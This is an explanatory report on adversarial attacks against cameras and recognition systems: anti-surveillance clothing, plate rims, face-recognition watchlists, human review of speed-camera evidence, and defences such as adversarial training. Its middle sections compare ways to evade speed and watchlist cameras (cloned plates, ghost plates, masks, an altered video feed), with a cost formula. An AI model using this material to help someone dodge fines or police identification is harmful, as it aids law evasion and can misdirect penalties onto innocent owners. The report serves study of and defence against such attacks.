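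Successful dodging has an advantage over other errors because it produces no alert for an operator to check. An impersonation does produce an alert, and the operator can then compare the two faces.

### Clothes that promise protection

Several fashion companies now sell "adversarial clothing" as protection from facial recognition, but most of it works, if at all, on models other than those that recognise faces. Cap_able, an Italian company, makes knitwear with colourful patterns that it says deceive face-recognition software. According to Dezeen's *Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans*, the company tested the clothes on the object detector YOLO, which failed to detect the wearers or labelled them as dogs, zebras or giraffes. A jumper that stops YOLO from detecting a person does not alter the face, so software that looks for faces may still find and match it.

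The artist Simon Weckert made a green and pink "digital camouflage" shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, which detect people and their behaviour. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026), the reporter holds the shirt in front of himself and the detector's box around him disappears. Weckert says he can't promise that it works on the Berlin cameras, because the police won't disclose their software. He plans to release a new pattern with every new version of YOLO.

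A product that defeats one kind of software may not defeat another. In a test for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer wore various products while walking past a shop-bought AI camera. Several patterned garments prevented the camera from detecting the reviewer. A pair of reflective glasses did not, but they did stop the reviewer's iPhone from recognising its owner.

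Other designs add faces instead of hiding one. Adam Harvey, an artist, designed the 2016 HyperFace fabric with a pattern that software should interpret as eyes and mouths. The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* reports that he wanted to produce thousands of false hits, so that systems could not tell which faces were real. Euronews' *Anti-tracking fashion* (2026) describes similar prints from the company Urban Privacy. But a watchlist system compares each detected face separately, so false faces on a coat don't change the similarity between the wearer's real face and a reference photograph. They could still clutter the system's records, as Kate Rose's number-plate clothes were meant to do.

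In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier warned that much of this clothing may be "security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, he argues that there is no reason to trust the products without serious testing, and that even a tested product could stop working when the software changes. The face-paint experiment supports his second point, because its results differed between models.

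The makers' case rests only partly on whether the patterns work. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, claims practical protection, but he also told Hill (2026), in *‘Adversarial clothing’*, that the clothes make a public statement and encourage debate about privacy. Cap_able grew out of doctoral research by the designer Didero, who describes its products in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) as objects that "embody an ethical position". Clothes can do that even if every camera recognises the wearer. Schneier is concerned about people who buy them to hide and would have no way of knowing that a camera had matched their face.

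## What does human review catch, and what does it miss?

In New York City, Victoria and New Zealand, people check a speed camera's evidence before anyone is fined, so a pattern that fools the software must also get past them. These reviewers can correct many of the software's mistakes, but only for cars whose photographs reach them.

New York has the largest speed-camera programme in the United States, with more than 2,200 cameras. When radar detects a car going more than ten miles per hour over the limit, the camera photographs the car and its plate, according to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024). Verra Mobility, the contractor that maintains the cameras, reviews the images first and rejects those that don't meet the city's criteria. Technicians at the city's transport department review the rest. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report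 on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) states that the plate number, make and model must match official vehicle records before the city can fine the owner.

In the Australian state of Victoria, fixed cameras measure each car's speed twice with independent equipment, and the two results must match. Two officers then review the case separately. According to the Victorian Government's *Speed verification*, both must agree that there was an offence before the case goes to the police, who make the final decision. In New Zealand, NZTA's *How we confirm a safety camera offence* explains that staff at the transport agency confirm that the vehicle is clearly identifiable, use the plate number to look up the person responsible for it, and check the details again. If they can't clearly identify the vehicle, they send no notice. Neither procedure mentions comparing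 the car's make or colour with the register, and New York's audit doesn't mention colour.

Comparing the make and model is a good safeguard against impersonation. If the false number belonged to a random car, and 2% of cars shared the speeding car's make and model, the comparison would expose 98% of the errors, even if the reviewer never reread the plate. In Manteca, California, police also compare the red-light camera's photograph of the driver with the registered owner's official photograph, according to the City of Manteca's *Red Light Camera*.

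Because a rim like SPAR's leaves the characters uncovered, it might cause only a delay if the agency sends failed readings to a person who can type in the number. The reviewer can't help if the photograph doesn't show the number, as when mud covers it or a ghost plate is photographed in infrared.

### Rejected photographs in New York

Verra rejected 36.6% of speeding events in 2022 and 41.5% in the first half of 2023. NYC DOT puts the rejection rate for all of 2023 at 45% and attributes 65% of those rejections, or about 29% of all events, to drivers who deface, cover, fake or remove their plates. When the programme began, only about 10% of events were rejected for any reason.

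In the first half of 2023, missing or temporary plates accounted for 15.3% of events and obstructed plates for 6.7%, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding, Crashes*. New York officials call missing and temporary plates "ghost plates", but these don't involve the infrared trick. The obstructed group includes plates behind tape, paint or plastic covers, and plates that another vehicle happened to block. A computed pattern that made a plate unreadable to a person would presumably count as obstructed too, but the simpler causes are far more likely.

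The cameras have since improved. Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Re-Ups With Speed Camera Operator But Temp Tags Are Still Unticketable* (2026) reports that the share of speeding and red-light offences in which they could not identify the vehicle fell from nearly 22% in July 2024 to 13.3% in December 2025, as Verra replaced older equipment.

A correctly read plate doesn't always lead to a fine. New York's cameras can read temporary paper plates, but other states don't give the city access to the registration records, and a counterfeit plate has no record. Vehicles with temporary plates triggered the cameras more than 766,000 times in 2024 and 2025.

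Reviewers also reject photographs they should accept. The Comptroller's auditors examined 195 of the roughly 425,000 events that Verra rejected over six weeks in late 2022. Verra had wrongly rejected 12 and had no records to justify rejecting another 11. Reviewers had marked ten of the sampled events "No Vehicle Present", but four of those showed a vehicle. One camera in Queens recorded 702 events in a month, but the city could issue only 13 fines from them.

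The city couldn't find these mistakes itself, because its technicians saw only the events that Verra accepted. The contract gave the city no access to the rejected images, and Verra deleted them after 45 days. The city has agreed to get access to rejected events and check samples of them.

Wrongful fines are easier to find, because the person fined can object. Owners contested 2.82% of the notices from 2023, and judges found the owner not guilty in 18,801 of that year's 138,970 hearings (14%), which equals about 0.3% of the notices the city issued. The true error rate could be higher, since some people will pay a wrong $50 fine to avoid a hearing, or lower, since a judge may clear an owner for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

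### Images that nobody looks at

A radar-triggered camera photographs a speeding car whatever is on its plate. But with cameras that detect drivers holding phones, software analyzes a picture of every passing car and selects which pictures people will review.

*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (VAGO, 2026), a report by Victoria's auditor-general, describes how the state checks images from its phone and seatbelt cameras. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, the software sends images of 147 to human reviewers at the contractor, Jenoptik. The reviewers pass 7 to the police, who issue 6 fines. At one stage, two reviewers must independently agree, and a team leader decides if they don't. VAGO concluded that the process identifies offences effectively.

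The reviewers reject about 95% of the images the software flags, which prevents many wrong accusations. But they never see images of the other 853 vehicles, because the system deletes them automatically. If a pattern on a windscreen made the software miss a phone, no reviewer could correct the mistake.

Queensland's cameras operate on an even larger scale, with 208.4 million assessments by the software in 2024, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Some photographs were assessed more than once, for different offences. Staff at the contractor and then at the state revenue office review each possible offence. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that the software cut the number of cases that needed human review by 98%. The state could not afford to have people look at every image, so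 nobody will find the offences the software misses unless someone checks a sample of the images it rejected.

Victoria checks its software this way, but the checks conflict with drivers' privacy. Under state regulations, images the software rejects must be deleted within 24 hours, or within six months if officials need them for monitoring. VAGO found that the department in charge had kept some images for longer while it assessed the software's accuracy. A useful sample also has to be large. If the software missed one offence in every 1,000 images it rejected, reviewers would need to check about 10,000 to find ten.

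Average-speed cameras leave a similar gap. If each camera reads 90% of plates, as in the earlier example, 19% of cars have no match between the two ends of the road. On a road with 100,000 cars a day, the system has no speed for 19,000 of them. Staff could try to match the photographs by hand, but they wouldn't know which of the 19,000 drivers had been speeding.

### Why reviewers can't recover a missed face

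Watchlist cameras have the same weakness. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a face-recognition camera, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 80% of those ten and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other people. Now suppose all ten use a dodging method that halves their chance of detection.

| | No dodging | With dodging |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 8 | 4 |
| False alerts | about 10 | about 10 |
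| Alerts for the operator to check | about 18 | about 14 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 44% | 29% |
| Wanted people who pass unnoticed | 2 | 6 |

A perfect reviewer would dismiss all ten false alerts in both cases, but could do nothing about the four extra people the system missed. The operator probably wouldn't notice the attack either. The number of false alerts would typically vary by about three from day to day by chance, so 14 alerts instead of 18 would look like a quiet day.

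Dodging also makes the remaining alerts less reliable, since most are now false, and operators might start to take them less seriously. If the police lowered the match threshold to catch some of the people the system misses, operators would have more false alerts to check. To measure how many people it misses, the police would need to send volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist past the camera and count the alerts.

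Reviewers have a better chance of catching an impersonation because it produces an alert, and an officer can also speak to the person before deciding what to do.

### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised false alerts for ten people in that period, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers didn't stop four of them, and none of the false alerts led to an arrest. Eight of the ten were Black, a very uneven split, although ten is a small number.

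The Metropolitan Police then tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. Sussex Police, on England's south coast, had 61 alerts in three months and reported that none were false, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

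These figures are much better than those in the worked example, where false alerts outnumber true ones. They suggest that officers can handle the few false alerts they get without arresting the wrong person. But a strict threshold may explain why there are so few, and counts of arrests and false alerts don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

A trial at London railway stations had very different results. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. This could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras, or that the system missed everyone who did, perhaps because they deliberately evaded it.

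### Wrongful stops and arrests

Police also use face recognition to search for a suspect after a crime. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in the United States in recent years. We can't calculate an error rate from that count without knowing the number of searches.

Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly identified him as a cheque-fraud suspect in 2024 from a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank at the time. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*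 (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated face matches only as leads, so the written rule did not prevent the arrest.

A woman named Lipps spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. Her complaint says that police in North Dakota treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

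Comparing the two faces is a weak check in such cases, because the software has already searched for people who look like the suspect. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to convince a reviewer. A database of 10 million people then contains about 100 convincing lookalikes, and the software puts them near the top of its results. If the suspect isn't in the database, every convincing match is wrong. Evidence about where a person was at the time of the crime doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on appearance.

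None of these accounts mentions an adversarial perturbation. But a successful impersonation would give a detective the same kind of false lead.

Errors in plate-reader alerts can also lead to stops. Jalopnik reports that police detained Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen. It also mentions a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. An officer can catch a misread plate by comparing the photograph with the number on the list. That check doesn't help if the list is out of date, for example because it still includes a car that has been returned to its owner. To catch that kind of error, the officer would need to check the car's current status before stopping it.

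### When people overrule the machine

People sometimes trust a computer's answer too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over face matches describe something like it, but Victoria's phone-camera reviewers reject nearly everything the software flags, probably in part because they know most flags are wrong. A London officer who sees ten false alerts in a year has much less reason to doubt the next one, so a rare impersonation might be more likely to succeed against an otherwise accurate system.

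This comparison can't isolate automation bias, because looking for a phone in a photograph is a very different task from identifying a suspect. A better test would show reviewers the same pairs of faces, including some adversarial examples, with and without the machine's answer.

A reviewer can correct the result of an attack without noticing the attack. They could read the plate inside SPAR's rim and approve the fine without wondering about the strange shapes around it. The driver would still pay, but the agency would not learn that someone was trying to fool its software. Computed makeup would be even harder to notice because it is meant to look ordinary.

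A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 10% of wrong cases and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If the same lookalike faces fool them both, they both accept close to 10%. Evidence from another source, such as the make of the car or a record of where the suspect was, is therefore often more useful than another look at the same picture.

Reviewers also need enough time. New York issued about 5.9 million speeding notices in 2023. If each technician works 1,800 hours a year, nine could approve all the notices at ten seconds each, but spending a minute on each would take about 55. An officer on the street has to decide before the person walks away, though talking to the person may provide information that isn't in the picture.

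Reviewers need the authority to reject a case and should have no financial reason to approve it. Jenoptik's staff in Victoria can reject any image they aren't sure about. The police there pay to defend fines in court, which the Victorian Auditor-General's Office considers an incentive to get the decision right. New York's contractor gets no share of the fines.

Maryland law has similar protections. The 2021 text of Section 21-809 of the Maryland General Assembly's *Article* on transportation bans contractor fees that depend on the number of tickets and requires a police officer to sign a statement based on the images. If an owner asks for a review, it must go to someone who does not work for the contractor and took no part in any earlier review. The contractor must also pay damages if more than 5% of the cases it submits in a year are erroneous, including those where the plate in the picture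 doesn't match the car.

The damages clause covers only cases that the contractor submits, so wrongly discarding a valid one doesn't count towards the 5%. A contractor that isn't sure about a plate therefore has good reason to drop the case. This protects innocent owners, but it also means that a speeding driver can escape a fine just by making the plate too hard for a reviewer to read with confidence.

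## What do people who want to evade these systems do instead?

A driver can hide a number plate with mud, and a saboteur can put a bag over a stop sign. Neither needs a model, a printer or any knowledge of the camera's software. Some researchers therefore argue that an adversarial perturbation is rarely an attacker's best choice.

### Easier ways to get the same result

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues accepted that perturbations fool models but questioned who would use them. Papers on defences usually assumed an attacker who starts with a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would have to attack under those limits and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, get past copyright software by cropping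 the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it.

Knocking over a road sign is easier and more reliable than adding a subtle adversarial pattern, which takes expertise to compute and may not transfer to the car's model. Knocking the sign over also works in any light and from any angle. Wind knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. At a guarded door, an intruder would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses printed with an adversarial pattern, because the disguise also fools the guard.

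Gilmer and colleagues thought a misread number plate would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so a driver would do better to hide the number from people as well, with a retractable cover, fake mud or a clear spray. This example has held up worse than their others. The sprays hardly work, and some misreadings never reach a reviewer, such as those that leave an average-speed camera without a match. But the argument still holds, because mud and covers do hide the number from both cameras and people.

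In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that security measures raise an attacker's costs and that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. To see what attackers choose in practice, they examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. They went through about half of the 9,174 pages that a commercial detector was unsure about in July 2022, stopping when they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, restyled the company's name or left it out, none of which requires computing gradients.

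Phishers control every pixel of their pages, so they could use a computed perturbation more easily than a driver could. This makes their preference for crude tricks more significant. However, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how someone made a page without asking that person.

Attackers can also compute a pattern without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is how Kaznacheev and colleagues made their forehead patch. So even if attackers don't use gradients, they may still use computed patterns.

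### Cloned plates and unpaid fines

A cloned plate carries another vehicle's registration number. The camera reads it correctly, and the fine goes to that vehicle's owner. Transport for London (TfL) cancelled 7,274 penalties linked to cloned plates in 2021 and 16,553 in 2022, according to *Sadiq Khan backs crackdown on number plates* (Visavadia, 2026).

Part of that rise probably came from the expansion of London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (Ulez), where cameras enforce a £12.50 daily charge on older, more polluting vehicles. MoneySuperMarket notes that the zone grew to 18 times its original size in October 2021, so 2022 was the first full year with many more cars to penalise. TfL told MoneySuperMarket that cancellations for cloning were less than 0.5% of all penalties.

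That share leaves out victims who paid or failed to prove their case, and it may include some cars that nobody cloned. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Transport for London (25 023 154)*, a man kept receiving penalties for a vehicle that wasn't his. The software had mistaken another vehicle's plate for his, with no attacker involved, and TfL blamed the way its cameras read particular letters.

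Human reviewers can't easily catch a cloned plate, because criminals copy plates from cars that look like their own. BNMA's *I got £8,500 in Ulez fines* (2026) gives a driver's account of receiving 77 penalties for a car of the same make, model and colour as their own. TfL rejected the driver's appeal. Checking the make and model works well against a random false number, but a cloner chooses a number that passes the check.

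These London figures exclude cars with no plates, while New York's include them but combine them with temporary plates. British police figures are harder to use. Road Safety GB's *Thousands of drivers using illegal ‘ghost plates’ to dodge speed cameras* (2025) reports 21,683 incidents involving illegal plates in 2024, but that total includes plates with the wrong font or spacing.

Many drivers let the camera identify them and then don't pay, a problem that a better plate reader wouldn't fix. Drivers owed TfL nearly £800 million in Ulez fines by September 2025, according to Honest John's *TfL now owed nearly £800m in unpaid ULEZ fines* (2025), and TfL considers nearly all of the evaders persistent, according to the BBC's *Nearly all Ulez fine evaders are persistent*. The parliamentary inquiry into number plates estimated that ghost plates cost TfL £49.8 million a year, but the two figures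 aren't directly comparable because the debt is a running total and the inquiry's figure is an annual estimate that TfL has not endorsed.

False paperwork can also send a fine to the wrong person. A court convicted London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the tax on a Nissan Micra after the licensing agency's letters went to a Gordon Ramsay restaurant. Khan says he was the victim of a scam (Geo News, *London Mayor Sadiq Khan says he is victim of scam*, 2026). Other people vandalise the cameras, like the offender in The Skeptic's *The sentencing of a ULEZ camera vandal* (2026).

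### Covered faces and an altered video feed

A mask hides most of the face from every face-matching model, so the wearer doesn't need to know which one the police use, but people notice it. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a site where guards don't know the banned visitors by sight but make sure that everyone's face is visible. A disguise there has to look natural and leave the face mostly uncovered, so computed makeup of the kind Guetta and colleagues tested would have an advantage over a mask. On an ordinary street, though, a scarf or a medical mask may attract no attention.

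There is little data on how often people cover their faces to avoid watchlist cameras, because a covered face produces no alert, fine or appeal to count.

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, added himself to a face-recognition watchlist at a busy London station, then walked through the monitored area while a face-swap program put Tom Cruise's face over his own in the camera feed. The system, which British police also use, never flagged him, according to ESET's site WeLiveSecurity.

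Moore's own face was in front of the camera, but the matching model received a picture of Tom Cruise and correctly reported that it didn't match Moore. This was not a physical attack, because nothing changed in front of the lens. It wasn't an adversarial perturbation either, since a model that resisted every perturbation would have returned the same result.

The demonstration shows that a watchlist system can't be trusted if someone can tamper with its video. It doesn't show that a passer-by could do the same, because Moore could change both the watchlist and the feed, and WeLiveSecurity doesn't explain how. WeLiveSecurity also doesn't mention a walk with the software switched off, which would have shown whether the system could recognise him.

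### What worries people in the industry

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 40 people working in industry. Of these, 78% thought visible attacks on face recognition were more harmful than faint changes to pixels, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All 40 agreed that cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

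The survey supports Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about faint perturbations, but it doesn't justify dismissing computed patterns in general. The "visible" group included adversarial patches, which participants ranked among the three most harmful types. The participants were anonymous recruits from an online work platform, and they judged the attacks after reading descriptions and performance figures that the researchers had chosen.

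One of those attacks, the researchers' own AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photograph of someone's face so that the system accepts the print as a live person. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38, and in the best conditions 88% of the prints got through an open-source system. On two commercial products, only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 photographs passed the check for a live face. Cao and colleagues chose the colours at random here because they couldn't tune them to the products. Even without coloured light, 7% of prints had got through the open-source system, so the light may have contributed little to the 3.2%.

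AdvColor is an impersonation attack on unattended systems such as door locks. The attacker shows the camera a picture of another person under a coloured lamp, which would not help someone avoid a watchlist.

### Searching for real incidents

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports about AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In a talk the following year, they said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

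That search is more than four years old and predates most of the plate and clothing projects. Later papers don't necessarily add to it. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, repeats the conclusion that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but cites the 2022 paper for it.

The result also depends on what counts as adversarial. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same 100 phishing pages as evidence that attackers are adopting adversarial techniques, though it too describes the attackers as relying on their knowledge of phishing rather than the usual methods from image research.

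A search that found no cases would show that nobody had publicly reported one in words the search could find. It would be decent evidence against frequent attacks with obvious victims, such as a series of crashes at altered signs, but much weaker evidence against evasion, because people who evade a system successfully have every reason to keep quiet and its operator may never notice.

Suppose each successful use has a 1% chance of ending up in the database. After 100 uses, the chance of finding no reports is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 300 uses it is about 5%, so if the database is empty, there probably haven't been 300 uses. But if the chance of a report is one in 10,000, there is still about a 37% chance that the database would be empty after 10,000 uses.

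Several companies sell clothing with computed patterns, so people already wear them outside research. But there is no confirmed case of such a pattern making a working camera system fail and letting somebody escape a fine, a stop or an arrest.

### When a computed pattern could be worth the trouble

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may take longer to detect. A town will soon replace a fallen stop sign, but may leave one with a few odd stickers up for months. A computed pattern can also be selective, like the infrared sign attack that someone could switch on for a single car.

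An adversarial rim around a plate may be legal, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed theirs to comply with Texas law. A driver with a cloned plate has no innocent explanation, and Castle (2026), in *Police could seize cars instantly in war on cloned plates*, reports that police in Britain could gain the power to take such cars on the spot. Mud is also easy to explain as an accident, at least the first time an officer asks about it.

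The table compares the main options. The ratings are rough judgements from the evidence so far.

| Method | Cost | Visibility to people | Legal risk | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned plate | Low | Looks ordinary | High | High, until the real owner complains |
| Missing or covered plate | Almost none | Obvious | High | High |
| Ghost plate | Low | Hard to spot | Moderate to high | Depends on the camera's lighting |
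| Computed plate rim | Under $100, plus time | Odd but readable | Disputed | About half of reads blocked on a known model |
| Covered face | Almost none | Obvious | Depends on the place | High |
| Computed makeup | Low, plus time | Looks ordinary | Low | Good on one model, unknown on police systems |
| Altered video feed | Access to the system | None in the street | High without permission | One successful demonstration |
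| Removed or covered sign | Almost none | Obvious | High | High, unless the car has a map |
| Computed pattern to hide a sign | Moderate, plus expertise | Usually noticeable | High | 2 of 30 combinations on production cars |

For a speeding driver, reliability matters more than the price of the method, because every failure brings a fine:

expected cost per trip = K/n + (1 − s) × F + c × L

The device costs K to make and lasts n trips. The method works with probability s, and the speeding fine when it fails is F. On each trip the police notice the method with probability c, and the penalty for using it is L.

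In an example with invented numbers, a speeding fine is £100, and a crude method of evading it costs nothing and works 95% of the time. If the police notice the method once in 500 trips and the penalty is £1,000, the expected cost per trip is £5 in speeding fines plus £2 in penalties, or £7. A lawful computed pattern that costs £80, lasts 200 trips and works half the time has an expected cost per trip of £0.40 for the pattern plus £50 in fines, or £50.40. It would have to work about 93% of the time to match the crude method. If the penalty for the crude method were the loss of a £10,000 car, the pattern would need to work only about 75% of the time. Heavier penalties for cloned and covered plates could therefore make computed patterns more attractive, as long as the patterns stayed legal.

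Researchers often don't account for the time and skill an attack requires, and AI assistants reduce both. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, described by Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team of two needed 320 queries but took 42 days. A lone competitor used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers usually count queries, and by that measure the slower attack looks easier. AI assistants can now write the code for a plate pattern, as they did for the Texas rim, so far more people could attempt one.

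People trying to evade these systems would still struggle to find out whether their method worked. Swearingen ran millions of tests on open-source detectors and still couldn't determine from them how a Flock camera would respond. An assistant can't supply that kind of feedback, because speed cameras and police watchlist systems don't disclose it.

The tradeoff is different for drivers who obey traffic laws but object to having every journey recorded. They pay no fine when a pattern fails, so blocking even half the reads may be worthwhile, whereas using a cloned plate would mean committing a serious crime to protect their privacy. Several developers of these patterns, including Harari and Rose, want to resist surveillance rather than avoid speeding fines.

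## Which laboratory defences protect a deployed system?

Most laboratory defences against adversarial perturbations change how a model learns or how it processes each image. Each defence assumes a particular kind of attack, such as faint changes to every pixel or one small sticker. People who alter plates, signs or faces can use other kinds, so a defence that works well in the laboratory may give a deployed system little protection.

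### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, makes the attacker's search part of the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as:

minimise over θ: E_{(x, y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expression in brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging perturbation within the limit ε. E is the average over the training images and their correct labels y. Training adjusts the parameters θ to keep this average worst-case loss small.

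The software takes a batch of images, alters each one with several steps of projected gradient descent, and adjusts the network's parameters so that it labels the altered images correctly. It then computes new perturbations for the next batch, because the network has changed. With seven attack steps per image, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

If the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack can fool the network. But training uses only the perturbations that the search finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search wasn't missing perturbations with much higher losses.

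Results have improved a lot since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the best model on the same dataset when the attack can change each pixel by at most 8/255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the best model classifies 62.12% correctly under attack with a limit of 4/255. Both models date from 2024, as do the newest entries in RobustBench, the public ranking Bunzel used.

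Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 30 ImageNet models in the ranking classify 73.1% of unaltered photographs correctly on average, 8.5 percentage points less than ordinarily trained models of the same design. Under attack, the 30 models average 46.7%. If an ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, adversarial training would raise overall accuracy only when attackers altered more than about 15% of the images. Computed patterns are almost certainly much rarer than that on the street, although a successful attack may do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

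Many early defences looked stronger than they were because researchers tested them with weak attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found that most of the original robustness figures were more than 10 percentage points too high. Gradient masking can cause such errors, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. AutoAttack therefore includes a random search that needs no gradient. An adaptive attack is a stricter test because the attacker designs it for the particular defence.

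### Why a sticker can get past this training

A simple classifier might add up 1,000 pixel values, all with weights of the same size. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8 units out of 255 can shift the total by 8,000 units. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture affects only 50 pixels, but if it changes each one by 200 units, it shifts the total by 10,000. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may therefore fail against the sticker.

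Glare and altered plates also fall outside the limit. Glare of 60 units is more than seven times the permitted change, though a person may still be able to read the plate.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether networks trained on faint image changes also resist physically realizable attacks in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They added simulated eyeglass frames with computed patterns to photographs of ten people. Under strong attacks, the best network trained on faint changes identified fewer than 40% of the faces. It also identified fewer than 70% of the unaltered faces, about 20 percentage points below the original network. Against simulated stickers on stop signs, the best such network was less than 50% accurate.

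Wu and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. It can prove that sufficiently faint changes will not alter the answer, but its accuracy was below 20% against the glasses and slightly above 60% against the stickers. Adversarial training worked much better against the faint changes the networks had trained on. Networks trained instead on images with a computed rectangle in a damaging position were highly resistant to both the glasses and the stickers. All these attacks were digital, with no printing or photography.

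Researchers have since extended adversarial training to models that combine images and language, as in *Double Visual Defense* (2025). The training is meant to protect against small perturbations, and is unlikely to stop a car from following instructions written on a sign.

### Patches on real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, tested training on patches at a much larger scale. They used 14,651 road signs from street photographs and wrote software that places a digital patch on each with a realistic size, angle and brightness. They checked the realism by taking 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without printed patches, then comparing the real patches with the software's versions.

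The attacker in these tests knew each detector's parameters and computed one patch for each type of sign. The defence was to train the detectors on signs with computed patches in random positions. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or misclassified. The small patch was 10 inches square, and the large attack used two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | No patch | Small patch | Two large patches |
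|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patches | 3.1% | 3.8% | 13.9% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| YOLOF, trained on patches | 21.0% | 22.5% | 57.7% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% |
| DINO, trained on patches | 9.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

Training removed nearly all the effect of the small patch. It protected YOLOF much less against the large patches, which are about the size of the patches used in earlier stop-sign attacks.

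The trained DINO did better with patches than without them, so Hingun and colleagues suspected that it had become too attuned to the patches in its training. They tried stronger attacks, including a separate patch for every sign. In a simpler version of the test, with 11 groups of signs, this raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16% on the trained Faster R-CNN and from 0.1% to 2.7% on the trained DINO. They tentatively concluded that the protection was real but called for more research because the result was so surprising.

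It is unclear whether the training makes detectors less accurate on unpatched signs. Hingun and colleagues report a loss of about five points of average precision, but their results for 100 types of sign show no loss on any of the three detectors. The five-point figure may come from the simpler version of the test.

The choice of test images also greatly affected the results. The small patch succeeded against the trained Faster R-CNN 43.9% of the time on artificial signs pasted into photographs, but 5.1% of the time on real signs. A manufacturer that relied on the artificial test might have rejected a useful defence. REAP still uses single photographs and digital patches, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a moving car would respond correctly.

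### Covering the picture piece by piece

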